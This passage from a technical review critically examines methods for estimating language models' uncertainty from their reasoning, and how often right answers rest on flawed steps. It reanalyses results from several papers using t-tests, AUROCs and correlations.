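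The average is 0.66. The wrong explanation matches the original more closely than the short correct one does because it repeats two facts from the question. If the model subtracted every time and used the same words, the score would be a perfect 1.

Tanneru and colleagues define this average as the explanation's uncertainty, but it rises as the explanations agree more. In their results they call it explanation confidence, which is a more accurate name.

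For explanations that score the importance of words, agreement is the share of the top three words that have the same rank in both lists. If two of the three swap places, agreement falls from 1 to 1/3. Words with equal scores can swap arbitrarily, such as "Jake" and "Steven" in the paper's example, which each got 20% of the importance.

Tanneru and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in their explanations. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% across both kinds of explanation and five question sets, and barely varied. They call this overconfidence, though 94% would be about right if nearly all the explanations were sound. The lack of variation is a bigger problem, because a score that is almost always the same can't help anyone decide which explanations to trust. It's also unclear what the percentages refer to, because the general chain-of-thought template defines confidence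 as certainty that the reasoning is correct, but prompts used in the probing experiments, including the one for GSM8K, define it as certainty that the answer is correct.

### The t-tests in the appendix

Tanneru and colleagues used 100 questions from each set. SVAMP and ASDiv contain arithmetic word problems like those in GSM8K. The other two sets are StrategyQA and Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In the main text, they include a chart for GPT-3.5 and report that explanation confidence was higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

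The appendix tests this difference separately for each model, question set and probing method. The t statistic is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, and a positive value means that right answers had the more consistent explanations. Bold marks p < 0.05:

| Question set | GPT-3.5, reworded | GPT-3.5, resampled | InstructGPT, reworded | InstructGPT, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
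| GSM8K | −0.10 | 0.74 | 1.57 | **3.24** |
| SVAMP | 1.79 | 1.23 | **2.64** | 0.77 |
| ASDiv | 1.30 | 1.79 | **3.76** | **5.18** |
| StrategyQA | −0.28 | −0.98 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Sports Understanding | 1.39 | 1.09 | −0.85 | 0.70 |

Only 4 of the 20 tests reach p < 0.05, all of them for InstructGPT on arithmetic. None of the ten GPT-3.5 tests does, although the main chart shows GPT-3.5. In six of the 20 tests, including all four on StrategyQA, explanations vary more when the answer is right.

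The InstructGPT result is probably real. About one test in 20 would reach p < 0.05 by chance, and three of these four would remain significant after a strict correction for running 20 tests. The GPT-3.5 result is harder to interpret, because tests this small can miss a useful signal. If a model got 80 of the 100 questions right, and the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the difference would reach p < 0.05 only with an AUROC of about 0.64 or more. With 90 right answers, the AUROC would have to be about 0.68. Five of GPT-3.5's six arithmetic differences are positive, which could reflect a weak link or luck.

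An AUROC for each set would have been more useful than a t-test, because a t statistic grows with the number of questions even if the score gets no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tanneru and colleagues added checks in a 2024 revision. They report that right answers still scored better at other temperatures, and that changing the entailment model made little difference. They still used 100 questions per set.

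### Turning explanations into graphs

Da and colleagues argue that a list of steps doesn't show how the steps depend on each other. One of their example questions is what season it is in Canada if it is summer in Australia. The model first lists the sub-questions it needs to answer, such as where each country is and how the Earth's tilt affects the seasons. It then answers them and arranges the answers into a graph that runs from the question to the conclusion, with the answers as nodes and the sub-questions as edges. The locations of Australia and Canada are on separate branches, which meet at the statement that the two countries are in opposite hemispheres.

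The graph has a clearer structure than ordinary prose, but the model builds it in response to several prompts. It may differ from the chain of thought the model would have written if asked only the question.

To compare two graphs, Da and colleagues find the cheapest way of turning one into the other. Replacing a node or an edge costs 1 minus the similarity of the two texts' embeddings. Deleting one costs 1 minus its average similarity to the others in its own graph, so a redundant step is cheap to remove. The total cost is the distance between the graphs. With ten explanations per question, the distances fill a 10 × 10 matrix D, and the uncertainty is

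U = Var(D)

The variance measures how much the distances differ from each other, which isn't the same as how large they are. Suppose that any two explanations are either identical, with a distance of 0, or different, with a distance of 1. The diagonal of the matrix holds each explanation's distance from itself, which is always 0, so the table gives the variance with and without it:

| Ten explanations | Average distance between pairs | Variance without the diagonal | Variance with the diagonal |
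|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine identical, one different | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Two groups of five | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All different from each other | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

If all ten explanations differ equally, the distances off the diagonal are all the same, so their variance is zero. Including the diagonal raises the variance to 0.09, but that is still lower than when nine of the ten explanations agree. The average distance, which Revalor and colleagues use, puts the four cases in the right order. Real distances are never exactly equal, and larger ones may well vary more, so the variance could still be a rough guide to uncertainty.

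Graph size also affects the variance, because the distance between two graphs adds up the differences over all their nodes and edges. If every graph had twice as many steps, with similar differences between them, the distances would double and the variance would quadruple. Some of the extra steps may be harmless, since Da and colleagues found that models, particularly GPT-4o-mini, often include sub-questions that contribute nothing to the conclusion.

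#### Results

Da and colleagues tested whether uncertainty falls as faithfulness rises, using early answering to measure faithfulness. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 20 questions and calculated correlations at the level of these subsets. A good method should have a negative correlation. The table compares theirs with whichever of four simpler baselines had the most negative one:

| Model | GSM8K, graphs | GSM8K, best baseline | BoolQ, graphs | BoolQ, best baseline |
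|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.43 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | +0.12 | −0.14 | +0.01 | −0.09 |

BoolQ is a set of yes-no questions. Da and colleagues also built a geography set, GeoQA, but don't give its correlations. A baseline did better than their method in 4 of the 10 comparisons, although they describe the method as consistently better. Even the strongest correlation, −0.43, leaves over 80% of the variation in faithfulness unexplained. They also report no confidence intervals, and 1,000 overlapping subsets of the same questions provide far less information than 1,000 independent observations would.

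The graph method did worst on Phi-4, which Da and colleagues attribute to the model's trouble producing valid graphs. But the method beat every baseline on Llama-3-8B, which had the same trouble.

One of the baselines is Tanneru and colleagues' agreement score. It rises with agreement, so it should correlate positively with faithfulness if it works, but seven of its ten correlations are negative, including the −0.40 in the table. Da and colleagues define the baseline as agreement and don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, more consistent explanations were usually less faithful, which contradicts Tanneru and colleagues. If they did, the older method beat the new one on GSM8K for both the DeepSeek model and Phi-4.

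The strongest correlation for any method was in the opposite direction to the one expected. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a baseline that estimates uncertainty from how far explanations entail each other had a correlation of +0.68 with faithfulness, so explanations tended to be more faithful when they were less consistent with each other. The baselines other than the agreement score had positive correlations in 22 of 30 cases. Question difficulty could explain this, because harder questions can raise both the variation between explanations and the early-answering score.

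### What a link with faithfulness can show

Da and colleagues' early-answering score is 1 minus the share of shortened explanations that lead to the final answer. If a model answers 6 after one step of its explanation, 6 after two and 28 after all three, one of the three answers matches the final answer, so the score is 0.67. If it answers 28 each time, the score is 0.

A high score therefore means that the model needed its explanation, whether or not the answer was right. A model that output 28 after one step, 28 after two and 6 at the end would also get 0.67. Da and colleagues call the score "ground truth" faithfulness, but it has the same weaknesses as other early-answering measures. It also depends on the explanation's length. The full explanation always counts as a match, so the highest possible score is 0.5 for two steps and 0.9 for ten.

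In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the model depended most on its reasoning chains on the question sets where it was least accurate. An uncertainty estimate that is most confident where early answering gives high scores could therefore be most confident on the hardest questions. An estimate that does well on this test might even be worse at catching wrong answers.

Tanneru and colleagues' evidence on faithfulness has further problems. For chains of thought, they had only one faithfulness score for each of five question sets. They report that higher explanation confidence went with higher faithfulness for four of the five. Even if those four were in perfect order, this would be weak evidence, because five randomly ordered points contain four in increasing order about 14% of the time (17 of 120 orderings). Differences in difficulty between the sets could also produce the pattern.

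For word-importance explanations, the test is partly circular. Tanneru and colleagues replaced the important words in a question with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation gave the synonyms the same ranks. Explanation confidence also measures whether the ranking stays similar when the question changes slightly or the model is sampled again. A model that ranks words consistently will score well on both the synonym test and explanation confidence, whether or not those words influenced its answer.

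Da and colleagues recommend their method for judging how trustworthy a response is, but they don't compare its uncertainty estimates with answer correctness in either the main experiments or the appendix. This check would have been easy to add because GSM8K and BoolQ both come with answer keys.

### Later tests against answer correctness

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest later test. Its method, RACE, compares a reasoning model's main response with five other samples. A smaller model first condenses each chain of thought to the steps needed for its answer. A classifier then estimates how strongly each step of the main chain contradicts the sampled chains, and RACE gives more weight to the steps that matter most for the answer.

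RACE adds three other signals: how much the answers vary, how well the main chain predicts the sampled answers, and how much of the original chain the condensed version leaves out. A language model labelled the main answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. These are the average AUROCs for five reasoning models on HotpotQA:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Contradictions between full chains | 0.62 |
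| Contradictions between condensed chains | 0.77 |
| Variation in the answers | 0.76 |
| All signals except contradictions | 0.76 |
| All four signals | 0.79 |

Chains of thought did contradict each other more when the answer was wrong. But the condensing model is given each response's final answer and keeps the steps that lead to it. If one response concludes that Steven has 28 peaches and another that he has 6, their condensed chains will contradict each other at the last step. Some of the 0.77 must come from this disagreement between answers. Comparing only chains that reach the same answer would show how much the reasoning adds beyond the answers. The table gives a rough indication, since including contradictions raised the AUROC by less than 0.03.

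The full chains were much less useful, probably because reasoning models explore ideas they later drop, and these ideas vary between attempts even when the answer is right. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, variation in answers alone had an average AUROC of 0.77 across six reasoning models, and adding contradictions between full chains lowered it to 0.67. Tanneru and colleagues' agreement score might have the same problem with modern reasoning models because it treats every step equally.

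#### Using explanations to predict the answer

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, sample five explanations and record the probability the model gives to every answer option after reading each one. They then average these probabilities, giving more weight to explanations that the model judges to be logically consistent with the question. They don't measure how similar the explanations are to each other.

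On five multiple-choice datasets, this method had an average AUROC of 0.802 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.789 for self-consistency. For GPT-4, its best version reached 0.859, compared with 0.801. However, its calibration error was higher than self-consistency's for GPT-3.5 and about the same for GPT-4.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the answer probabilities. In an ablation with GPT-3.5, the probabilities alone had an average AUROC of about 0.81, and weighting the explanations by consistency added less than 0.01. Weighting alone, with each explanation counting towards a single answer, reached only 0.77. These results support using explanations to find out which answers a model would give, but offer little evidence that judging the explanations themselves helps.

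Becker and Soatto also compared explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote for right and wrong options in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The average log-probability of the text was slightly higher for the right options, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The consistency judgements separated right from wrong options better, mainly because a group of explanations for wrong options scored distinctly low.

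#### When all the answers agree

Variation between explanations would be most useful when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because self-consistency can't detect those mistakes. In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that might help in such cases. They sampled five solutions per question from each of five models, on eight benchmarks, and tried to identify the questions where at least one of a model's five solutions was wrong.

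This target favours the entropy of the answers. If the five answers differ, at least one must be wrong, so entropy gives no false positives as long as the grader recognises equivalent answers. It can miss an error only when all five answers are wrong in the same way. On AMC-23, a small set of competition problems, its AUROC was 1.00 for all five models.

On MATH-500, however, entropy's AUROC averaged only 0.79. If entropy is zero whenever the answer is right, a question with five identical wrong answers ties with every correctly answered question, and the AUROC counts each tie as half. An average of 0.79 would then mean that about 43% of the questions with a wrong answer had five identical wrong answers. Errors in the answer key or the grading could account for some of them. Either way, there is a lot of room for a second signal to improve on entropy.

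The dispersion of the responses' embeddings, a simple measure of how much the responses vary, was not a good predictor of whether the final answer was correct. Its average AUROC was 0.63 on MATH-500 and 0.67 on a set of 993 generated arithmetic problems. For two of the models, it was close to chance on the arithmetic problems.

Chaudhury and colleagues had more success with the model's preferences among its own solutions. In each of five trials, the model compares four pairs of solutions, and a statistical model turns those choices into a ranking of all five solutions. They then measure how much the ranking changes between trials and how evenly the preference is spread within a trial. Combining the second measure with answer entropy raised the average AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.79 to 0.82.

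On MATH-500, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to be less accurate when its rankings were unstable (a rank correlation of −0.37), but more accurate when its preferences were evenly spread (0.42). Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that preferences are evenly spread when several solutions are plausible. If all five solutions are sound, the model has little reason to prefer one, even when they use different methods. A measure that treats every difference between explanations as uncertainty would penalise those right answers.

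The preferences were much less useful for factual questions. On HotpotQA, Claude's preferences were almost evenly spread whether its answers were right or wrong. Adding the preference measures to answer entropy lowered its selective-prediction score (higher is better) from 0.839 to 0.742.

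## How often does a right answer rest on wrong reasoning, and does uncertainty reveal it?

Variation between explanations is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, but uncertainty might still reveal bad reasoning. An answer key can't catch a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer. In a 2026 study of frontier models on physics questions, 16% of right answers came with a false step, but only about 1% depended on one. Other studies report rates from 3.5% to 100%, largely because they use different problems and define errors differently. Uncertainty tends to be higher at false steps, but few researchers have tested whether this holds when the answer is right.

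### Errors behind right answers in physics

Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. They left out multiple-choice questions to reduce lucky guesses. They then labelled the final answer and the first false step of each solution separately:

| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
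| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

They sorted the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step by the role of the error. The last column shows the average share that eight language models caught when they graded the solutions without the reference answer:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repaired it, or made it while exploring an approach | 8 | The model claims that a matrix has rank 1, then calculates the correct rank and uses that | 45% |
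| It concerned something the question didn't ask for | 7 | The model misdescribes the phase of a wave, but the question asks for its amplitude | 45% |
| It was a calculation error that didn't affect the result | 7 | The same wrong factor of 1 or −1 appears twice and cancels out | 57% |
| It undermined the argument for the answer | 2 | The model discusses the wrong quantity, which happens to change in the same direction | 88% |

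The example in the last row comes from a question asking whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude goes down and answered "down", which is right because the frequency also falls. The other question in this group asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model wrongly inferred that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

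Only these two of the 154 right answers (1.3%) rested on wrong reasoning. With so few cases, the true rate for similar questions could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 4.6%.

The count of 24 is also uncertain. In a pilot, six people independently labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time about the answer and 86% of the time about whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time about the exact step. The biggest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning. In the main study, the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. The labelling process also used the reference answers, which may have made it easier to miss subtle errors in solutions with right answers.

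Yeadon and colleagues also corrected the answer key for 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Those questions account for 42 solutions, so with the original key, false mismatches between answers and reasoning could have outnumbered the 24 genuine ones.

### What an answer check misses

Suppose a check knows whether each final answer is right, and nothing else. If it flags every solution with a wrong answer, it finds 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raises no false alarms on the 130 sound ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two success rates:

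balanced accuracy = ½ (83/107 + 130/130) = 0.888

This result looks high for a check that misses every flawed solution with a right answer and can't locate errors. Because the check gives only two possible scores, its AUROC for detecting flawed solutions is also 0.888.

Without the reference answer, none of the eight language-model graders matched this balanced accuracy. Their scores ranged from 0.525 for a small DeepSeek model to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5. Each grader also gave a percentage for how likely the solution was to contain an error. Only Fable 5's percentages had a higher AUROC (0.901) than the answer check.

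An uncertainty estimate could therefore seem very good at detecting flawed reasoning when it detects only wrong answers. The reverse is also true. A perfect detector of false steps would have an AUROC for answer correctness of

130/154 + ½ × 24/154 = 0.92

For comparison, a perfect detector of unfaithful chains would have an AUROC of only 0.64 on the expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench. When step validity and answer correctness are this closely linked, a high AUROC can't show which of the two an estimate measures. Testing the estimate only on right answers separates them, because the answer check's AUROC there is 0.5.

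#### Graders with the reference answer

Giving graders the reference answer can make them look better at checking reasoning than they are. Yeadon and colleagues gave graders the reference answer and warned them that a right final answer can follow a false step. The share of flawed solutions the graders caught rose by 0.299 among solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence of improvement among those with right answers, where the change was −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). For solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it, not far above chance.

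Another experiment kept the solutions fixed and changed the reference answer for seven of the graders. When the prompt presented a solution's own wrong conclusion as the correct answer, the share of flawed solutions they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no reference answer. In 177 cases, a grader had found the exact first false step without a reference answer. The same graders passed the solution in 55% of these cases when given the false answer, and in 1% when given the true one.

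Conversely, flagging rose by 0.580 when a false reference answer contradicted a sound solution. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although only the reference answer had changed.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, also found that giving models the right answer did little to help them find wrong steps. They tested four models on three types of error, with and without the answer, and 11 of the 12 differences were not significant. Step labels from a model that has seen the answer key may thus partly reflect whether the final answer is correct, rather than whether the steps are. ChainUQ's judge avoids this particular problem because it assesses the steps without the reference answer.

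### Rates in other subjects

Other studies have measured flawed reasoning behind right answers in several ways. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics find the earliest error in each solution. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used Claude as the judge. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) graded proofs step by step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Mahdavi and colleagues checked solutions to olympiad problems by hand. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored each reasoning chain and counted scores below 0.8 as flawed. Outside mathematics, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* reviewed the reasons a model gave for its answers to an image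 quiz for doctors.

| Task | Year | Models | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2024 | Qwen and Llama | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2024 | Qwen and Llama | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 2024 | Qwen and Llama | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 2024 | Qwen and Llama | 51.8% |
| Medical image quiz | 2024 | GPT-4V | 35.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.3% |
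| Inequality proofs | 2025 | o1, Grok 3 mini | 87%, 92% |
| Olympiad shortlist problems | 2025 | o3-mini, o1, three others | 86%, 88%, 100% |
| GSM8K | 2026 | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | 44–63% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 2026 | The same three models | 59–84% |
| Physics, Humanity's Last Exam | 2026 | Three frontier models | 15.6% |

The four ProcessBench rows are the best evidence that the rate rises with difficulty, because the experts followed the same rules for all four. They also show that checking final answers misses a larger share of flawed solutions on hard problems. Half of the solutions in each set had wrong answers. Flagging those solutions would find 200 of the 207 flawed ones on GSM8K (balanced accuracy 0.98), but only 500 of 759 on Omni-MATH (0.83).

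But the experts found this work hard. Zheng and colleagues required three of up to five experts to agree on the same step, and discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. They also counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, a stricter rule than the one Yeadon and colleagues used.

Different definitions probably explain most of the difference between the two GSM8K rows, since ProcessBench also includes small models such as Qwen2-7B. Definitions matter for the proof studies too. A model can find the right answer to an inequality problem without a rigorous proof, and o1's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 8.0% when the grading included the steps. The models in those studies are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

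One of Ye and colleagues' examples shows reasoning that is wrong by any definition. The problem asks for the fewest weighings that can identify a fake among four coins, which should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides wouldn't balance even if all four coins were genuine, so the model's deductions from the result fail, but it still gives the right answer, two.

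In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models list the defects in newer models' solutions to AIME 2026 problems. Solutions with a right answer averaged 0.99 defects, including 0.17 that the panel considered fatal. Those with a wrong answer averaged 4.86, including 2.31 considered fatal. An average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the right answers had a defect the panel considered fatal. This fits the physics results, in which most errors behind right answers did little harm, but Wang and colleagues didn't validate the panel's severity ratings.

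#### Medical images

GPT-4V chose the right option for 81.6% of the questions in the medical quiz. When its answer was right but its reasoning was flawed, the most common flaw was misreading the image. *MedQA-MM* (2026) suggests that a model could describe a scan wrongly and still get the right answer from the patient's history or the wording of the options. Across six sets of medical image questions, open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

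In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts found errors in 44 of 202 reasoning steps, and 77% of these errors were misunderstandings of an image. The results don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they can't be compared with the rates in the table.

### Does uncertainty rise at the false step?

Finding a false step requires a separate uncertainty score for each step. Token probabilities can provide these scores, but they can be low where nothing is wrong and high at a mistake. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. A Llama model began its last sentence with "At the end of the match", and "At" had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. The mistake came earlier, when the model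 wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder instead of "right", and "left" had a probability of 0.773.

Wen and colleagues instead test how easily a token's probability changes. They add a tiny amount of random noise ε to the embeddings H of the question and the response, and repeat this 20 times. The uncertainty of token x_t is

Var[log P(x_t | H + ε)]

In the example, one perturbation barely changed the probability of "At", from 0.252 to 0.248, but lowered that of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. An adversarial version replaces the random noise with a small perturbation that makes the whole response less likely, and measures how much each token's log-probability falls. It takes about 0.28 seconds for a response that takes 12.8 seconds to generate, but it needs access to the model's embeddings and gradients.

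They tested these scores on 300 responses with a false step for each of three small models, in both mathematics and logic. GPT-5.6 marked the first false step, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 93.9% of 180 cases. Each sentence counted as a step, and its score was that of its most uncertain token. The table shows how often the first false step was among the most uncertain 10% or 20% of steps, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject:

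| Method | Top 10% of steps | Top 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 19% | 36% |
| Negative log-probability | 20% | 37% |
| Resampling and comparing sentences | 21% | 32% |
| TokUR (small changes to the weights) | 27% | 45% |
| Random perturbation | 34% | 51% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 39% | 54% |

Picking steps at random would give about 10% and 20%, or somewhat more for short responses because the test always flags at least one step. All the methods therefore give some information about where reasoning goes wrong, and adversarial perturbation gives the most. But someone who inspected the top 20% of steps would still miss the first false step almost half the time. On GPQA, with larger models, adversarial perturbation ranked that step in the top 10% for 32% to 36% of responses.

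These results are mostly about wrong answers. Wen and colleagues included every response with a false step, whether its final answer was right or wrong, but note that few of these responses had right answers. When they repeated the test with wrong answers only, the adversarial version's results changed by at most one percentage point. They did not report separate results for right answers with a false step, so the method could fail on those without affecting the averages much.

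The scores also rank steps only within one response. They aren't comparable across questions, so they can't show whether a response contains an error.

#### Correct but fragile steps

A model can be uncertain about a step and still get it right. In one response, the number 34 was correct but had a high perturbation score, and when the model regenerated that step, it sometimes wrote 32 or 38. Wen and colleagues call such steps fragile. High uncertainty here would count as a false alarm when judged against an answer key or a step label, even though the model could easily have made a mistake.

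One test for fragile steps used responses in which every step was correct but the self-consistency of the answer was 0.7 or less. Each flagged sentence was regenerated ten times to measure how often it came out wrong. The riskiest sentence in adversarial perturbation's top 10% came out wrong 19% to 31% of the time on average, depending on the model and subject, compared with 9% to 23% for token entropy. The paper doesn't report the figure for randomly chosen sentences, so it's hard to tell how much of this risk the methods detected. The test covers right answers, but only those with sound reasoning.

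#### Entropy at the start of a failure

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at how token entropy changes around the first error. They split a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's chains on AMC and AIME competition problems into segments, and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid, with human checks. Over 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the chain. Average entropy spiked at the segment where the failure began, and was higher in invalid segments than in valid ones (p < 0.001).

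The p-value shows that average entropy differs between valid and invalid segments, but not how well entropy would identify an invalid one. Part of the difference may also come from position, because failures tend to start early and Grünefeld and colleagues found that uncertainty often falls over the course of a chain. The spike is better evidence because it comes from comparing the failing segment with its neighbours.

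This study provides no evidence about false steps in reasoning that reaches the right answer, because a segment counted as invalid only if its error prevented the model from reaching that answer.

Zhu and colleagues also used the spikes to improve accuracy. When entropy is unusually high at the start of a segment, their method, GUARD, tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest entropy. It also cuts off hesitation late in a chain. GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the rule for late hesitation, accuracy was 53.0%, so most of the improvement depended on that rule and not just on detecting spikes.

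#### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors produce little uncertainty. In one of Wen and colleagues' failure cases, a Qwen model read that a tractor was the second-oldest vehicle and concluded that it was the second-newest. Several harmless words had higher uncertainty scores than the mistake.

A wrong plan can be just as hard to detect. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a solution that multiplies 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never calls for, and then calculates everything correctly. In 67.1% of failed solutions, every equation was true. A detector that looked for signs of error in the text flagged 12% of the solutions with a wrong plan, but 18.3% of the correct ones. This detector didn't measure uncertainty, but an estimate based on the model's hesitation could have the same weakness if the model follows the wrong plan confidently.

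### Tests on right answers alone

Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, report results for the cases that the other two studies pooled or excluded. They trained a Llama model to solve GSM8K problems with a calculator, and had GPT-5 label its steps and answers. In 60 of 879 test solutions, the answer was right despite a false step. In one of these, the model assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old, which the problem didn't say. The answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of their ages.

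They compared a single score for the whole solution with separate scores for each step, where one low-confidence step was enough to flag the solution. The table shows the share of the 60 solutions that each method flagged:

| Method | One score per solution | One score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 5% | 0% |
| Self-certainty (from token probabilities) | 13% | 22% |
| Predictor trained on hidden states | 17% | 27% |
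| Llama as judge | 13% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 50% | 30% |
| Llama trained to score solutions or steps | 37% | 60% |

The model's stated confidence was almost useless, and self-certainty wasn't much better. The best method was trained on labels for individual steps. Even its 60% is hard to interpret, because Mavi and colleagues don't report how many sound solutions with right answers each method flagged at the same threshold. A method can flag more flawed solutions simply by flagging more solutions overall.

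When they scored the methods against final answers instead of step labels, the step-by-step scores did slightly worse and the whole-solution scores did better. Validating against final answers can therefore favour whole-solution scores, even though scoring each step was better at finding flawed reasoning behind right answers for four of the six methods.

A process reward model, which is trained to score reasoning steps, can help identify right answers that rest on flawed reasoning, but it misses many of them. Ye and colleagues ranked right answers by their average step score and removed the lower half. This removed 65.9% of the solutions that Claude had judged flawed, whereas removing a random half would have removed about 50%. The share of right answers with flawed solutions would fall from 26% to about 18%.

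Internal signals may do better. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes on the activations of five models detected errors inserted into the context with an AUROC above 0.98, but they didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer. Scoring the probes against final answers on these problems would therefore make them look useless, even though they detected the inserted errors well. Verbalised confidence didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Inserted errors may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes, so the probes would still need to be tested on natural errors, such as those in the physics solutions.

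## How well do the estimates predict correct answers in reasoning models?

Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought than the models in most early work on uncertainty, so older results may not apply to them. The best low-compute method in the comparisons below is to run the model twice and combine its stated confidence with whether the two answers agree, which gives an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the subject. Reasoning usually makes stated confidence more useful, but on questions a model can't answer, it can make the model more confident in its mistakes. It also makes the probability of the answer tokens a much worse predictor of correctness. Nearly all of these results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and most are for open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

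### Comparing the estimates

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, drawing ten responses to each question. One estimate was the average verbalised confidence of the responses that gave the most common answer, another was the self-consistency of that answer, and the combined score was the average of the two. They then calculated how well each estimate would have done with only one, two, five or eight of the responses.

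Suppose a model answers the peaches problem twice and gets 28 both times, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%. Self-consistency is 1, the average stated confidence is 0.85, and the combined score is 0.925. If the model instead answers 28 with 90% confidence and 6 with 80%, there is no majority, so the method picks an answer at random. If the method picks 28, self-consistency is 0.5, the stated confidence is 0.9, and the combined score is 0.70.

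These are the average AUROCs:

| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 response | Stated confidence, 8 | Self-consistency, 8 | Combined, 2 | Combined, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 sets) | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects (8 sets) | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects (6 sets) | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

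The combined score did better on average with two responses than either of its parts did with eight. This also held for 14 of the 17 individual sets, all except AIME, GPQA and law.

The combination probably works so well because stated confidence breaks ties in self-consistency. Two responses can only agree or disagree, so self-consistency has two possible values and leaves many pairs of answers tied. A disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.25, and stated confidence would have to differ by more than 50 percentage points to outweigh it. The score therefore mostly ranks answers by agreement and uses stated confidence to order ties. If the two responses agree on 90% of the questions the model gets right and 49% of those it gets wrong, self-consistency alone has an AUROC of 0.705, about what Del and colleagues found for mathematics, and 49% of the pairs are tied. If stated confidence orders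 73% of the tied pairs correctly, the AUROC rises to 0.82, not far below the 0.842 in the table.

Del and colleagues conclude that combining the two signals helps most in mathematics, but this depends heavily on AIME, which makes up a third of the mathematics average despite having only 60 problems. The AUROC of a single stated confidence on AIME was 0.576 for gpt-oss-20b, one of the models, with a standard deviation of 0.21. In the table, replacing one stated confidence with the two-response combination raises the mathematics average by 0.129. Without AIME, the gain is 0.079, close to the 0.064 in the other two groups.

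Stated confidence usually predicted correct answers better than self-consistency did, but with eight responses, self-consistency did better on AIME, law, physics and engineering. In law, its AUROC was 0.668, compared with only 0.594 for stated confidence.

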